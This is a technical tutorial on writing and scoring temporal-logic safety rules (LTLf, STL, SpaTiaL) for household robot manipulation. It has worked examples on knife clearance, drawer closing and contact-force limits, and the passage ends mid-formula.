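# Writing temporal-logic safety specifications for manipulation and household robot tasks

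## What a temporal-logic safety specification is and how it is used to test robots

A temporal-logic safety specification is a formula that states what must and must not happen while a machine runs, and in what order or within what time. Temporal logic adds words about time, such as "always" and "until", to ordinary true-or-false logic. Engineers have long used it to check software and digital circuits. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) traces how roboticists adopted it, first for hand-designed controllers and later for robots controlled by trained neural networks. It is useful for robots that grasp, carry, pour and open things in a home because a program can calculate from a recording whether the robot kept the rule, and can do so for thousands of recordings without a person watching.

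### Traces, predicates and operators

Such a recording is called a trace, and it contains the sequence of states in one run, from first step to last. Each state holds what the simulator or the sensors report at that step, such as the position of the arm, the force on the gripper and whether the drawer is open. A predicate is a true-or-false statement about a single moment, such as "the jar is closed". Many predicates compare a measured quantity with a threshold, for example "the cup is at least 10 cm from the table's edge".

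Temporal operators specify when predicates must hold along the trace. *Always*, written G for "globally", means that a predicate holds at every step, as in "the kettle always stays upright". *Eventually*, written F for "finally", means that it holds at one or more steps, as in "the robot eventually closes the fridge door". *Until*, written U, links two conditions. In "the gripper holds the glass until the glass stands on the table", the grip must last until the glass is standing there, and the glass must eventually stand there. Operators can also be nested. "Always, if the oven is open, then eventually the oven is closed" rules out a run that ends with the oven open.

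Recordings of household robot runs are finite, which affects what "eventually" and "always" mean. *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2018) explains that on a finite recording, "eventually" fails if the awaited event has not happened by the last step, while "always" holds if nothing went wrong during the recording. A run therefore satisfies "the kettle always stays upright" even if the kettle tips over one second after the recording stops.

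### The knife rule as a formula

Suppose, for example, that a one-armed robot carries a kitchen knife from a worktop to a drawer in 8 seconds while a person stands nearby. The rule requires a clearance d of at least 0.30 m between the knife and the person, a blade angle θ of at least 60° away from the person, and a contact force f of at most 40 N. These limits are illustrative and are not taken from any standard.

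A logic of bare true-or-false statements has no place for metres or seconds. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced, works on real-valued signals and puts time limits on the operators. (Two relatives are LTLf, which orders true-or-false events over a run that ends, and spatial logic, which starts from geometric relations such as "inside".) In STL the knife rule fits on one line, with ∧ for "and":

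G[0 s, 8 s] (d ≥ 0.30 m ∧ θ ≥ 60° ∧ f ≤ 40 N)

At every moment from 0 to 8 seconds, all three limits hold.

The full language needs very little more. With x for a signal, or a quantity computed from several signals, and c for a constant, this grammar generates every formula about the future:

φ ::= x ≥ c | ¬φ | φ ∨ ψ | φ U[a, b] ψ

The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". The interval from a to b sets how far ahead to look, counting from the moment of evaluation. The other operators are shorthand. "Eventually φ" means "true until φ", "always φ" means "not eventually not φ", and "if φ then ψ" means "not φ, or ψ".

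### From a verdict to a margin

A verdict of kept or broken throws information away. A knife that passes 31 cm from the person and one that passes 90 cm away both keep the clearance limit. Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, were among those who replaced the verdict with a number, the robustness: by how much a trace satisfies the formula, if the number is positive, or violates it, if negative. A program computes it from the inside of the formula outwards:

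- For x ≥ c, the robustness at a given moment is the margin x − c. For x ≤ c it is c − x.
- "Not" changes the sign.
- "And" takes the minimum of the two scores, "or" the maximum.
- "Always" takes the minimum over all moments in its interval, "eventually" the maximum.
- "Until" considers each moment at which the second condition might take over. It takes the smaller of two numbers, the second condition's score at that moment and the first condition's worst score before it, and then keeps the best result over all such moments.

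The rule that "and" takes the minimum follows from the rules for "not" and "or". "φ and ψ" means the same as "not (not φ or not ψ)", and changing the signs of both values, taking the maximum, and changing the sign of the result gives the minimum.

The whole knife rule would put metres, degrees and newtons into one minimum, which is a problem in its own right. The clearance clause alone, G[0 s, 8 s] (d ≥ 0.30 m), shows the arithmetic. Suppose the trace has five steps:

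| Time (s) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance d (m) | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Margin d − 0.30 (m) | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

"Always" takes the smallest margin, so the robustness is +0.04 m. If the knife had been 0.27 m away at the third step, the robustness would have been −0.03 m.

A designer might use "until" to require clearance only until the blade lies at least 0.05 m below the drawer's rim. Suppose the blade is above the rim for the first three steps, 0.07 m below it at 6 seconds and 0.08 m below it at 8 seconds. The depth margins at those last two steps are 0.02 m and 0.03 m, and the smallest clearance margin before either step is 0.04 m. The score for ending the clearance requirement at a given step is the smaller of the depth margin at that step and the smallest clearance margin before it. That gives 0.02 m at 6 seconds, 0.03 m at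 8 seconds and a negative score at any earlier step. The robustness is the highest of these scores, +0.03 m.

Bartocci and colleagues state two properties that make the score trustworthy. First, the sign of a nonzero score always matches the true-or-false result. Second, if a trace scores +0.04 m, any other trace that differs from it by less than 0.04 m at every step also satisfies the rule, so a sensor error of 0.03 m could not have turned a violation into a pass.

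The number also reflects only the worst moment, so a knife that dips to 0.34 m once gets the same score as one that hovers there for the whole carry. A program working on samples doesn't score what happens between them, as Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025) point out in *RTAMT* for the discrete-time version of STL. The steps in the table above are two seconds apart, so a hand could reach towards the blade and withdraw without the movement appearing in the table.

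### Monitors

A monitor is the program that does this scoring. It reads a trace step by step and reports whether the trace violates a formula. For STL, it usually reports the robustness as well. RTAMT is a library that builds such monitors from STL formulas and connects them to ROS, a widely used software framework for robots. In its introductory example, a signal must never exceed 1.1. A run that peaks just under the limit has a robustness of +0.048, and one that exceeds it has a robustness of −0.198.

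Monitoring takes little computation. Bartocci and colleagues give a method whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the trace. By contrast, no algorithm can prove in general that a system satisfies an STL formula in every possible run, even for simple classes of system. A monitor can work offline, on a finished recording, or online, while the robot is still moving. An online monitor has only the trace so far. If the worst margin in the first four seconds of the knife carry is 0.04 m, the final robustness could be 0.04 m or anything lower. Once a margin turns negative, nothing later can undo the broken "always", so a tester can stop the simulation early to save time. With "eventually", however, the monitor cannot report a failure until the time allowed has run out.

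### The falsification loop

A monitor only scores the runs it receives, so somebody still has to choose them. If the person stands two metres away in each of a hundred simulations, the knife rule may well hold in all of them. Falsification automates the choice by searching, in a loop, for test conditions under which the system violates its specification.

A simulator takes one set of conditions, such as where the person stands, how fast they step forward and how far the drawer is open, and produces a trace. The monitor computes the trace's robustness score. An optimiser uses this score and earlier ones to choose new conditions that may score lower, and the simulator runs again. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) describes a version that stops at the first negative score or when it reaches a limit on time or runs. The optimiser needs access only to the input conditions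 and output signals, not to the controller's internals.

The robustness score helps an optimiser search for conditions that make the robot violate the specification. Suppose the person stands 1.2 m from the robot's path in one run, 1.0 m in the next and 0.8 m in a third, and the scores are 0.31, 0.17 and 0.04 m. Because the score falls as the person gets closer, the optimiser would next try a position closer still. A monitor that returned only verdicts would have reported "kept" all three times, leaving the optimiser to guess. Scores rarely change this regularly. *D4+* (2025), a work on driving manoeuvres, notes that robustness gives the optimiser no gradient to follow. Many tools therefore use methods that need only the scores. Simulated annealing, for example, repeatedly makes random changes to the conditions and favours those that lower the score.

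A negative score comes with a concrete failing run that anyone can replay, and the organisers of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for such tools, check submitted inputs by replaying them. A search that finds no violation is much weaker evidence. Most of these tools depend on random guesses, so, as *Causality-Aided Falsification* (2017) observes, their failure to find one does not prove that none exists.

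The method has been tested mainly outside household robotics. None of the competition problems listed in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) involves a robot that picks anything up. The problems include a car's automatic transmission, a line of cars following one another, an F-16 that must not hit the ground and a pacemaker.

### Policies that learn from data, and why success is not safety

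In recent manipulation research, the system under test is often a vision-language-action policy (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the knife in the drawer", into robot motions. OpenVLA and Nvidia's GR00T are examples. In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) define such a policy as a function from an observation and an instruction to a probability distribution over actions. The same kitchen and instruction can therefore lead to different motions in two rollouts (a rollout is one execution of a policy on one task). The network also has no line of code that an inspector could read to learn how it handles knives. Testing from the outside, with a monitor and a search, therefore suits such a system well.

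Robot researchers have mostly judged these policies by task success, usually meaning whether the objects end up where they should. A robot that has the knife in the drawer after 8 seconds succeeds by this measure, even if it swept the knife past the person's face. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) gives less dramatic examples. A robot can contaminate a clean bowl on the way, let go of an object too early or do things in the wrong order and still reach the correct final state.

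Peng and colleagues measured how often robots break a safety rule while successfully completing simulated household tasks. Their monitor only observes, and the run continues after a violation, so the task result and the safety verdict stay independent. Between 6 and 21% of the successful rollouts broke the rule. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake of treating a safe run as a successful one, since a robot that never touches the knife also never breaks the knife rule.

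### Why household rules are hard to write

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, compare manipulation with navigation and legged walking and conclude that manipulation concentrates problems that the other two face only in part. One of these is physical contact. As a robot nears an obstacle, its clearance shrinks gradually and the robustness shrinks with it, but contact force changes abruptly. While a gripper approaches a plate, the force is zero, so the margin under a 40 N limit stays at 40 N until they touch. If the formula instead uses a yes-or-no predicate such as "touching", the standard definition assigns it plus or minus infinity, which gives an optimiser no intermediate values to follow. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) accordingly describes robustness as generally limited to continuous signals. Gear changes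 in a car are similarly abrupt, and one ARCH-COMP team, which blends robustness with search hints written by its engineers, gave robustness no weight on two of the four gear-change rules.

The formula above covers only one knife, but a kitchen drawer also holds scissors, skewers and a peeler. Huang and colleagues consider it impractical to write rules for each object, and instead attach them to properties such as "fragile". This shortens the list of rules, but the result then depends on someone having labelled every object correctly. If the skewer lacks the label "sharp", the monitor will pass a run in which the robot points the skewer at a child.

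Vagueness is harder to remove. People know roughly what it means to carry a knife carefully, though it might mean moving slowly, keeping the blade down, or waiting until the other person has gone past. The formula replaces these meanings with 0.30 m, 60° and 40 N. A robot can therefore satisfy it while swinging the knife around the person at full speed, with the knife 31 cm away and correctly angled.

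## Choosing between finite-trace logic, signal temporal logic and spatial logic

The knife rule needs STL because it includes quantities in metres, degrees and newtons. Many household rules contain no numbers. "Put the lid on before lifting the pot" specifies only the order of two events, so anyone writing it in STL has to invent thresholds. Other rules concern shapes. Whether a knife is inside a drawer depends on where both its tip and its handle are, which a single distance doesn't capture. The choice of language also affects what a tester can later do with the formula.

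### LTLf and its automaton

LTLf works with a fixed list of true-or-false predicates. At every step a program evaluates them on the simulator's state and keeps the set of those that are true, so a run becomes a sequence of sets. With p for a predicate, Peng and colleagues use this grammar in their ManiGuard benchmark:

ψ ::= true | p | ¬ψ | ψ ∧ ψ | X ψ | ψ U ψ

X means "at the next step". For a run whose last step is n, the formulas have the following meaning at step i:

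- p holds if p is in the set for step i.
- X ψ holds if there is a step i + 1 and ψ holds there. At the last step it is false, whatever ψ is.
- ψ₁ U ψ₂ holds if ψ₂ holds at some step j from i to n, and ψ₁ holds at every step from i to j − 1.

"Always" and "eventually" are shorthand, as in STL. A time limit has to be counted in steps, so in a recording with 20 steps per second, "within three seconds" would take up to sixty nested X operators.

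The finite-trace logic LTLf can express a goal and an ordering rule in one formula. *Stochastic Games for Interactive Manipulation Domains* (Muvvala, Wells and colleagues, 2024) uses it because a robot has to finish its tasks in finite time. In the paper's example, a robot builds an arch from three blocks. The first half of the formula requires that both supports eventually stand with the blue block on top of them. The second half requires that the blue block is never on top while a support is missing.

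A program can translate any LTLf formula into a deterministic finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and moves between them according to the predicates at each step. For "keep the jar on the table until it is closed", three states are enough:

| Current state | Jar closed | Jar open, on the table | Jar open, off the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting (start) | go to Released | stay | go to Violated |
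| Released | stay | stay | stay |
| Violated | stay | stay | stay |

If the robot lifts the open jar, the automaton enters the Violated state and stays there. The run up to that step is called a bad prefix because no continuation of it can satisfy the specification. A monitor built this way only needs to store its current state. Peng and colleagues compile a separate automaton for each clause before the robot moves, so their monitor reports which clause the robot violated and at which step.

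### Weak until and the idle robot

ManiGuard has one group of tasks in which the robot must close a hinged jar before carrying it, and another in which it must put a lid on a container first. The safety formulas are:

- Jar: (on(jar, table) W closed(jar)) ∧ G intact(jar)
- Lid: (on(container, table) W on(lid, container)) ∧ G ¬dropped(container)

"Intact" means upright and not dropped. The "weak until" formula φ W ψ is short for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ, so φ must hold until ψ does, but ψ never has to hold.

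Suppose the robot doesn't move and the open jar stays on the table for the whole run. With the ordinary, strong until, the formula is false because the jar never closes. As Peng and colleagues point out, an idle robot would then count as unsafe, although it hasn't carried an open jar anywhere. Weak until doesn't require the jar to close, so the formula holds and the robot's failure at its task isn't counted as a safety violation.

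Weak until and strong until have the same states and transitions in the automaton, and differ only on a run that ends in Waiting, which weak until accepts and strong until rejects. A monitor that looks only for bad prefixes can't detect this difference, because at every step of the idle run the robot might still close the jar. ManiGuard's released files write weak until as U, and the compiled monitor is the same under either reading. But a program that loads those files to evaluate finished runs, and reads U as strong until, its usual meaning, will report a violation for every run in which the robot left the jar alone.

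Weak until also stops constraining the robot once the second condition has held. A robot that closes the jar, opens it again and then lifts it upright satisfies the jar formula. The formula G (closed(jar) ∨ on(jar, table)) would rule this out, and an idle robot would still satisfy it. Similarly, once the lid has been on, the lid formula allows the robot to lose it on the way or carry the container upside down, as long as it doesn't drop the container.

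### What STL adds and what it costs

LTLf specifications still use thresholds, which are part of the predicates. In the jar tasks, "upright" means a tilt within 30°, and "closed" depends on the angle of the hinge. An LTLf monitor treats jars tilted at 2° and 29° alike, whereas an STL monitor that takes the tilt as a signal gives them margins of 28° and 1°. STL also allows deadlines, such as G (filled → F[0 s, 5 s] closed), which requires the robot to close the jar within five seconds whenever it is full.

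In return, the designer must supply a numerical signal and a constant for every condition, including those that are naturally yes or no. The monitor also needs more memory. For the five-second deadline, it must record how long ago the jar was full, whereas the automaton above stores only one of three states.

STL cannot refer back to the value a signal had when some earlier condition held. *Signal-Based Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Boufaied, Jukss and colleagues, explains this limit using oscillations. STL therefore cannot directly express a kitchen rule such as "never tilt the bowl more than 10° from the angle at which the gripper picked it up". An extension called STL* adds an operator that stores a signal's value for later comparison. Signal first-order logic adds variables for times and values, and was the only one of the three languages that could express every type of property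 in the paper's taxonomy. For the bowl, a simpler solution is to have a program compute the change in tilt since the grasp and pass it to the monitor as an extra signal.

### Relations between shapes

To express "the knife is inside the drawer" in STL, a user has to write code that turns two shapes into a number. *SpaTiaL* (Pek, Schuppe and colleagues, 2023) presents a specification language with such relations built in. It represents objects with convex shapes, which have no dents or holes. A cup is not convex, so the user can represent it as two cylinders, for its inside and outside, and three cuboids for the handle. Users can also define "phantom objects", which are regions with no physical counterpart, such as a zone the robot must not enter.

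Most relations rest on the signed distance between two shapes. It is positive when they are apart, zero when they touch and negative when they overlap. "Above" instead compares their extents along the vertical axis. Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable SpaTiaL*, restate the relations with explicit tolerances. Four of them are:

| Relation | Meaning | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| closeTo(i, j) | the gap is at most ε_c | ε_c − dist(i, j) |
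| Touch(i, j) | the gap or overlap is at most ε | ε − abs(clr(i, j)) |
| enclIn(i, j) | all of i lies inside j, at least δ from its boundary | −δ − (largest signed distance to j's boundary of any point of i) |
| Above(i, j) | the lowest point of i is at least κ higher than the highest point of j | min_z(i) − max_z(j) − κ |

Here dist is the shortest distance between the shapes, and clr is the signed distance between them. The signed distance in the enclIn row is negative for a point inside j. If the knife's outermost point is 2 cm inside the drawer and δ is 0.5 cm, the robustness of enclIn is −0.5 + 2 = 1.5 cm.

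These definitions can differ from ordinary usage. In the original SpaTiaL, "above" means only "not entirely below", so a mug and a plate standing side by side on a table are each above the other. The restated version fixes this but still ignores horizontal position, so a mug on a high shelf counts as above a plate at the other end of the kitchen. A strict enclIn fails in three dimensions when a knife rests on the bottom of a drawer. The signed distance at the point of contact is 0, so the robustness is −δ and enclIn evaluates to false even though the knife is in the drawer. A designer can avoid this by defining the drawer's interior as a phantom object that extends slightly below its floor.

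Simplified geometry changes the meaning further. *NL2SpaTiaL* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on translating instructions into such formulas, illustrates the relations with objects that have only a centre and a radius. A 30 cm knife is then represented as a ball 30 cm across. If the drawer's ball has to fit within its walls, the knife will never count as inside an ordinary cutlery drawer. Making the drawer's ball large enough to include the corners can let a knife hanging half out of the drawer count as inside.

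Pek and colleagues say that SpaTiaL expresses a fragment of STL over discrete time, because every relation is a real-valued function. It can't express more than STL, but the designer doesn't have to define a new signal for each pair of objects.

### What smoothing adds

Minimums and maximums make the score hard to optimise by following its gradient, the direction in which small changes improve it fastest. In the knife carry, the clearance margins are 0.32, 0.15, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.25 m. The score is the smallest of these, so small changes at any step but the third do not affect it. Standard geometry software also branches between cases and uses yes-or-no operations, which leave the gradient zero or undefined.

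*Differentiable SpaTiaL* replaces each maximum with a smooth formula, and each minimum with the corresponding formula with the signs reversed:

smooth max(x₁, …, x_N) = τ log(exp(x₁/τ) + … + exp(x_N/τ))

The temperature τ sets the amount of smoothing. The smooth maximum lies between the true maximum and τ log N above it, and the smooth minimum lies between the true minimum and τ log N below it. With τ = 0.01, the value used in most of the experiments, the five margins give a score of 0.0398 m, and the worst step still has 98% of the influence on the score. With τ = 0.1, the worst step has 46% and the next-worst 31%, so an optimiser can improve several parts of the motion at once. However, the score drops to −0.04 m, which is a failing score even though the run keeps the rule.

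That error is on the safe side, but others are not. Luo and colleagues prove that their smooth versions of directional relations such as Above never exceed the exact robustness. For closeTo, Touch and enclIn, the smooth score can exceed it by an amount that depends on the temperature, the number of corners and the spacing of the points sampled along the edges. The smooth score for "eventually" can also be too high, because the operator takes a maximum. A specification can therefore be violated even when its smooth score is slightly positive, so it is safer to optimise with the smooth score and judge the result with the exact one.

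In one experiment, the formula required a robot's gripper, moving in a plane, to stay away from obstacles and eventually be inside a goal region. The optimiser started with a path that violated the formula and adjusted it by gradient steps until it complied. In another, the program extracted relations and margins from 30 demonstrations of a pick-and-place task with three box-shaped obstacles. It kept only relations that every demonstration satisfied, then enlarged their margins as far as the demonstrations allowed. Because these margins are based on what the demonstrators did, they may be more cautious than necessary or not cautious enough.

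Smoothing a formula lets a falsification tool use gradients only if the simulator and the robot's policy are also differentiable. The formula's gradient measures how the score changes when objects move. A falsifier changes test conditions, such as where a person stands, and these affect the objects only through the simulator and the policy. If either one isn't differentiable, the falsifier has to search using scores alone.

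### Graphs of regions and learned representations

Another family of spatial logics describes a scene as a graph. *Specification mining and automated task planning for autonomous robots* (Liu, Jiang and Lin, 2020) uses a graph-based spatial temporal logic in which nodes stand for objects and categories. The operators "parent" and "child" move between levels, for example from "cup" to "tool", while "neighbour" refers to objects within a set distance on the same level. To describe relative position, the logic compares the intervals that two objects occupy along each of three axes. Two intervals can stand in 13 basic relations, such as "before", "meets" and "during", which gives 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 combinations. If two boxes have equal extents along both horizontal axes and the top of the first meets the bottom of the second, the second is exactly on top of the first.

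Liu and colleagues used the logic to learn the steps of setting a table from videos and then to plan them. Its categories suit rules about kinds of objects, but in its basic semantics a formula is either true or false, so it doesn't directly give a tester a margin to minimise.

All the languages so far require the objects' positions. A simulator provides these, but a robot in a real kitchen may have only camera images. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines predicates on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a trained neural network produces from images. An engineer supplies reference pictures, for example of an object that the gripper isn't holding. The predicate is true when the current image's embedding is close enough to that of at least one reference picture. "Always", "eventually" and "until"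 work as usual, but the grammar doesn't include deadlines.

The monitor's accuracy depends on how well the network distinguishes the relevant situations. In three simulated manipulation environments, the average F1 score was 0.817. (F1 combines missed events and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) For a block-sorting task, it was only 0.593. On recordings of real robots, the mean was 0.813, and the monitor got the order of the phases right in four of five episodes. A vision-language model scored 0.390 on the same recordings, but it was Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones.

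Users can set the threshold to favour caution. In a simple navigation task, a stricter calibration method raised the share of goal arrivals the monitor detected from 83% to 93%, but lowered the share of its detections that were correct from 87% to 79%. Embedding Temporal Logic also has a robustness score, but it measures distance between embeddings, so a margin of 0.006 can't be converted into centimetres. If the network confuses two situations, a positive score doesn't guarantee anything about the actual state of the kitchen.

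### One drawer rule in three languages

Suppose the robot must close the drawer only after the knife is fully inside. Because the drawer starts open, the rule can be "whenever the drawer is shut, the knife is inside". Unlike weak until, this rule also covers a robot that puts the knife in and takes it out again. The drawer counts as shut when it is less than 2 cm open. The knife counts as inside when it is within the drawer's interior and at least 0.5 cm from the boundary. As described above, this interior extends below the drawer's floor.

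- LTLf: G (shut → inside)
- STL: G[0 s, 8 s] (opening ≥ 0.02 m ∨ depth ≥ 0.005 m)
- SpaTiaL: G (¬Touch(front, cabinet) ∨ enclIn(knife, interior))

"Depth" is how far the knife's outermost point lies inside, and it is negative if part of the knife is outside. A successful run might look like this:

| Time (s) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening (m) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
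| Depth (m) | −0.40 | −0.15 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Larger of the two margins (m) | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.005 |

The LTLf monitor stores two truth values per step and reports no violation. The STL monitor stores two numbers per step and reports a robustness of +0.005 m. SpaTiaL gives the same robustness if the tolerance is 2 cm for Touch and 0.5 cm for enclIn, but calculates it from the objects' shapes and positions. To apply the rule to scissors, the designer replaces the knife's outline with that of the scissors. In STL, someone would have to write the code that calculates the depth.

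If the handle sticks out 2 cm above the rim when the drawer shuts, LTLf gives a violation at 8 seconds. In the other two languages, the margins at that moment are −0.02 m for the opening and −0.025 m for the depth. "Or" takes the larger margin, so the robustness is −0.02 m. It would also be −0.02 m if the knife were still on the worktop, half a metre away. The score reflects the smallest change that would satisfy the formula, which here is leaving the drawer open by 2 cm, and does not measure how badly the robot misplaced the knife. A tester who wants to rank violations by severity needs to measure the depth separately.

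### Choosing by purpose

LTLf and its small automaton are usually enough to monitor a rule about the order of events in a simulator. STL is the better choice for deadlines and for limits on distance, speed or force. If the robot has only camera images, the user can either estimate the objects' positions first or accept the errors of a monitor based on embeddings.

For falsification, STL and SpaTiaL provide a margin, whereas LTLf returns only true or false. SpaTiaL is more convenient than STL when the rule depends on the shapes of objects. The drawer example shows why it is worth calculating a few scores by hand before starting a long search.

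For planning, Muvvala and colleagues combine the automaton with a model of the robot's and a person's possible moves, then compute the strategy most likely to reach an accepting state, where the run satisfies the formula. Their model can include failures, such as a 10% chance that a grasp goes wrong. They also point out that a robot designed to stop as soon as the formula holds would stop after tidying a room even if a person were just reaching out to move something. Automata can also handle some deadlines. Lindemann and Dimarogonas use timed automata for a fragment of STL in *Efficient Automata-based Planning and Control under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*.

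A designer can also use the same rule for monitoring and planning. Pek and colleagues monitor a SpaTiaL formula through its robustness. For planning, they replace each spatial relation with a true-or-false predicate and translate the result into an automaton. Their planner looks for the shortest path to an accepting state and passes the next step to the robot's controller, along with the changes to avoid on the way. If the robot can't carry out that step, the planner removes it and looks for another path. The method ignores the robot's dynamics, so it may miss a workable plan or choose a roundabout one. It also leaves out time limits, so it preserves the drawer rule but drops the deadline from "close the drawer within five seconds".

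## Stating contact events and force limits as formulas

In the knife rule, the force clause looks just like the clearance clause, but its score gives a falsification search far less to follow.

### The plateau and the spike

Suppose the knife's handle hits the rim of the drawer on the way in. A recording with a step every 0.05 seconds might look like this, where a negative clearance means that the simulated shapes overlap slightly:

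| Time (s) | 6.00 | 6.05 | 6.10 | 6.15 | 6.20 | 6.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance, handle to rim (mm) | 32 | 18 | 4 | −2.8 | −1.1 | −0.6 |
| Contact force f (N) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 56 | 22 | 12 |
| Margin 40 − f (N) | 40 | 40 | 40 | −16 | 18 | 28 |

The robustness of G (f ≤ 40 N) is −16 N, but there is no sign of this in the first three columns. If the handle had missed the rim by 1 mm, the robustness would have been +40 N, the same as for a miss of half a metre. An optimiser that varies the drawer's position gets the same score almost everywhere and can find the collision only by chance. A true-or-false contact signal is worse, because a light brush and a hard blow both score −1 even if the designer replaces its infinite scores with +1 and −1.

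Real sensors show the same plateau. In *TORL-VLA* (2026), where robots lock latches, insert cups and grasp eggs, fingertip force readings are zero until substantial contact begins, and then vary continuously. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored recorded runs of 24 VLA policies in two simulated test suites, LIBERO (tabletop tasks) and RoboCasa-365 (kitchen tasks). In runs that broke a force limit, the longest stretch above the limit typically lasted one control step in LIBERO and four in RoboCasa-365, and the margin shrank little beforehand. An online monitor of force alone would therefore give almost no warning. By contrast, when a robot pushed a bystander object too far or tilted the object it held too far, the violation typically lasted dozens of steps.

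A designer can score even a true-or-false signal by when it changes. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) contrasts space robustness, the vertical margin used so far, with time robustness, which measures how far events could shift in time before the verdict changes. If a gripper may touch a pan only once the burner has been off for 60 seconds, a touch 75 seconds after shutoff has a margin of 15 seconds. This margin can guide a search when a rule limits the timing of contact, but not when it limits the force.

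### Continuing the score through the moment of touch

One remedy is to score the geometry instead of the force, using the signed distance that SpaTiaL's relations use. When two shapes overlap, Luo and colleagues set this distance to minus the penetration depth. For convex polygons, a program can find the depth by projecting both shapes onto the directions perpendicular to their edges, measuring the overlap along each direction, and taking the smallest. A fingertip that overlaps a drawer front by 2 mm horizontally and 30 mm vertically has a penetration depth of 2 mm, because a 2 mm horizontal shift would separate them.

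In the table, the clearance falls from 32 mm to −2.8 mm without a plateau, so it can guide a search. Clearance works well for a rule that forbids all contact, but it is a poor measure of force because the force at a given overlap depth depends on stiffness. The invented rim above pushes back with 20 N per millimetre, so 40 N corresponds to 2 mm. On a sponge, the same depth might mean less than 1 N. Outside a simulator, hard objects barely overlap, and a robot cannot measure the depth directly.

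A designer can instead use distance before contact and force afterwards. With d for the distance in millimetres, set to zero during contact, the combined signal could be:

s = 40 − f + min(d, 100)

Each millimetre of distance counts as one newton, up to 100 mm. For the six steps above, s is 72, 58, 44, −16, 18 and 28. The verdict is the same as before, because d is positive only when the force is zero, and the rule holds then anyway. But near misses now score lower than wide ones, so the search can follow the falling score until the handle touches the rim. The conversion of one newton per millimetre is arbitrary, and a score of 58 no longer measures how much extra force the rule would allow.

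The distance term helps only with contacts that the task doesn't require. A robot has to touch the drawer to put the knife down, so the distance reaches zero in every successful run. To find runs where the robot puts the knife down too hard, the search needs a signal that differs between gentle and rough contact before the contact happens.

### Limiting the approach speed

Speed is such a signal. If an object of mass m hits a springy surface of stiffness k at speed v, and nothing else pushes it, its kinetic energy goes into compressing the surface. Setting ½mv² equal to ½kx², with x for the greatest compression, gives:

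peak force = kx = v √(mk)

Suppose that the moving part of the arm and the knife together act like a mass of 2 kg. With a stiffness of 20,000 N/m, the peak force is 200 N for each metre per second of speed. The handle above approaches at 0.28 m/s, hence the spike of 56 N. Keeping the force below 40 N requires a speed of at most 0.2 m/s, which a designer could write as:

G (d ≤ 50 mm → v ≤ 0.2 m/s)

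The speed changes gradually, so the score falls as the robot approaches faster, and a monitor can report a violation before the impact. However, the limit depends on the surface, and if the rim were four times as stiff, it would have to be 0.1 m/s. A speed limit also doesn't stop a robot from touching a glass gently and then squeezing until it breaks.

### Brief impacts and sustained pressing

A single force limit applies equally to a 50-millisecond knock and a five-second press. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) shows the effect of this with a tool that monitors STL formulas in robot simulators. In one test, a LIBERO task, the robot turns on a stove and puts a moka pot on it. Two VLA policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, together succeeded in 99 of 100 runs. The researchers first limited every contact force on the robot to 140 N, following a standard for robots that work beside people.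 In 89 of the successful runs, the robot exceeded this limit while pressing the stove button, usually only briefly.

They then wrote a formula with two conditions:

(f < 280 N) ∧ F[0 s, 0.5 s] (f < 140 N)

SPECOLA uses past-time operators, so the formula requires that at each step the force is below 280 N and was below 140 N at some moment in the last half second. Of the 99 runs, 27 violated this formula, 23 through sustained presses and four only through single-step spikes above 280 N. Past-time operators avoid a problem with the usual forward-looking "eventually", which would count a press that begins at the last step of a recording as a violation because there are no later steps in which the force could drop.

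For the knife, a designer might allow brief forces of up to 80 N and require the force to have been at most 40 N at some moment in the last 0.1 seconds. The first condition's smallest margin in the table is 80 − 56 = 24 N. The second condition's margin at each step is the best of the last three steps, and its smallest value is 28 N, at 6.25 seconds. The robustness is the smaller of the two, +24 N, instead of −16 N. A steady press of 50 N would score −10 N from its third step onwards.

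The two-part formula would still let a robot press on the stove with 270 N indefinitely, as long as it eased off to 130 N for a single step every half second. A limit on impulse, which is force added up over time, prevents this. A steady 140 N for half a second gives an impulse of 70 newton-seconds (N·s), while the pulsing press, with ten steps per half second, gives about 128 N·s. STL has no operator for adding up a signal, so a program has to compute the impulse over the last half second and pass it to the monitor as an extra signal. Limiting it to 70 N·s is the same as limiting the average force over that half second to 140 N. A separate peak limit is still necessary, because a 300 N spike lasting 0.05 seconds contributes only 15 N·s.

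### Forces and torques in manipulation studies

The choice of temporal operator matters as much as the limit. Dhonthi, Schillinger and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints*, taught a real robot arm to pick up a shaft and insert it into a holder, using one demonstration for each of the two skills. An optimiser then adjusted the motion over 16 trials to satisfy this formula:

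F[0 s, 20 s] (gripper at the shaft) ∧ F (contact force < 2 N)

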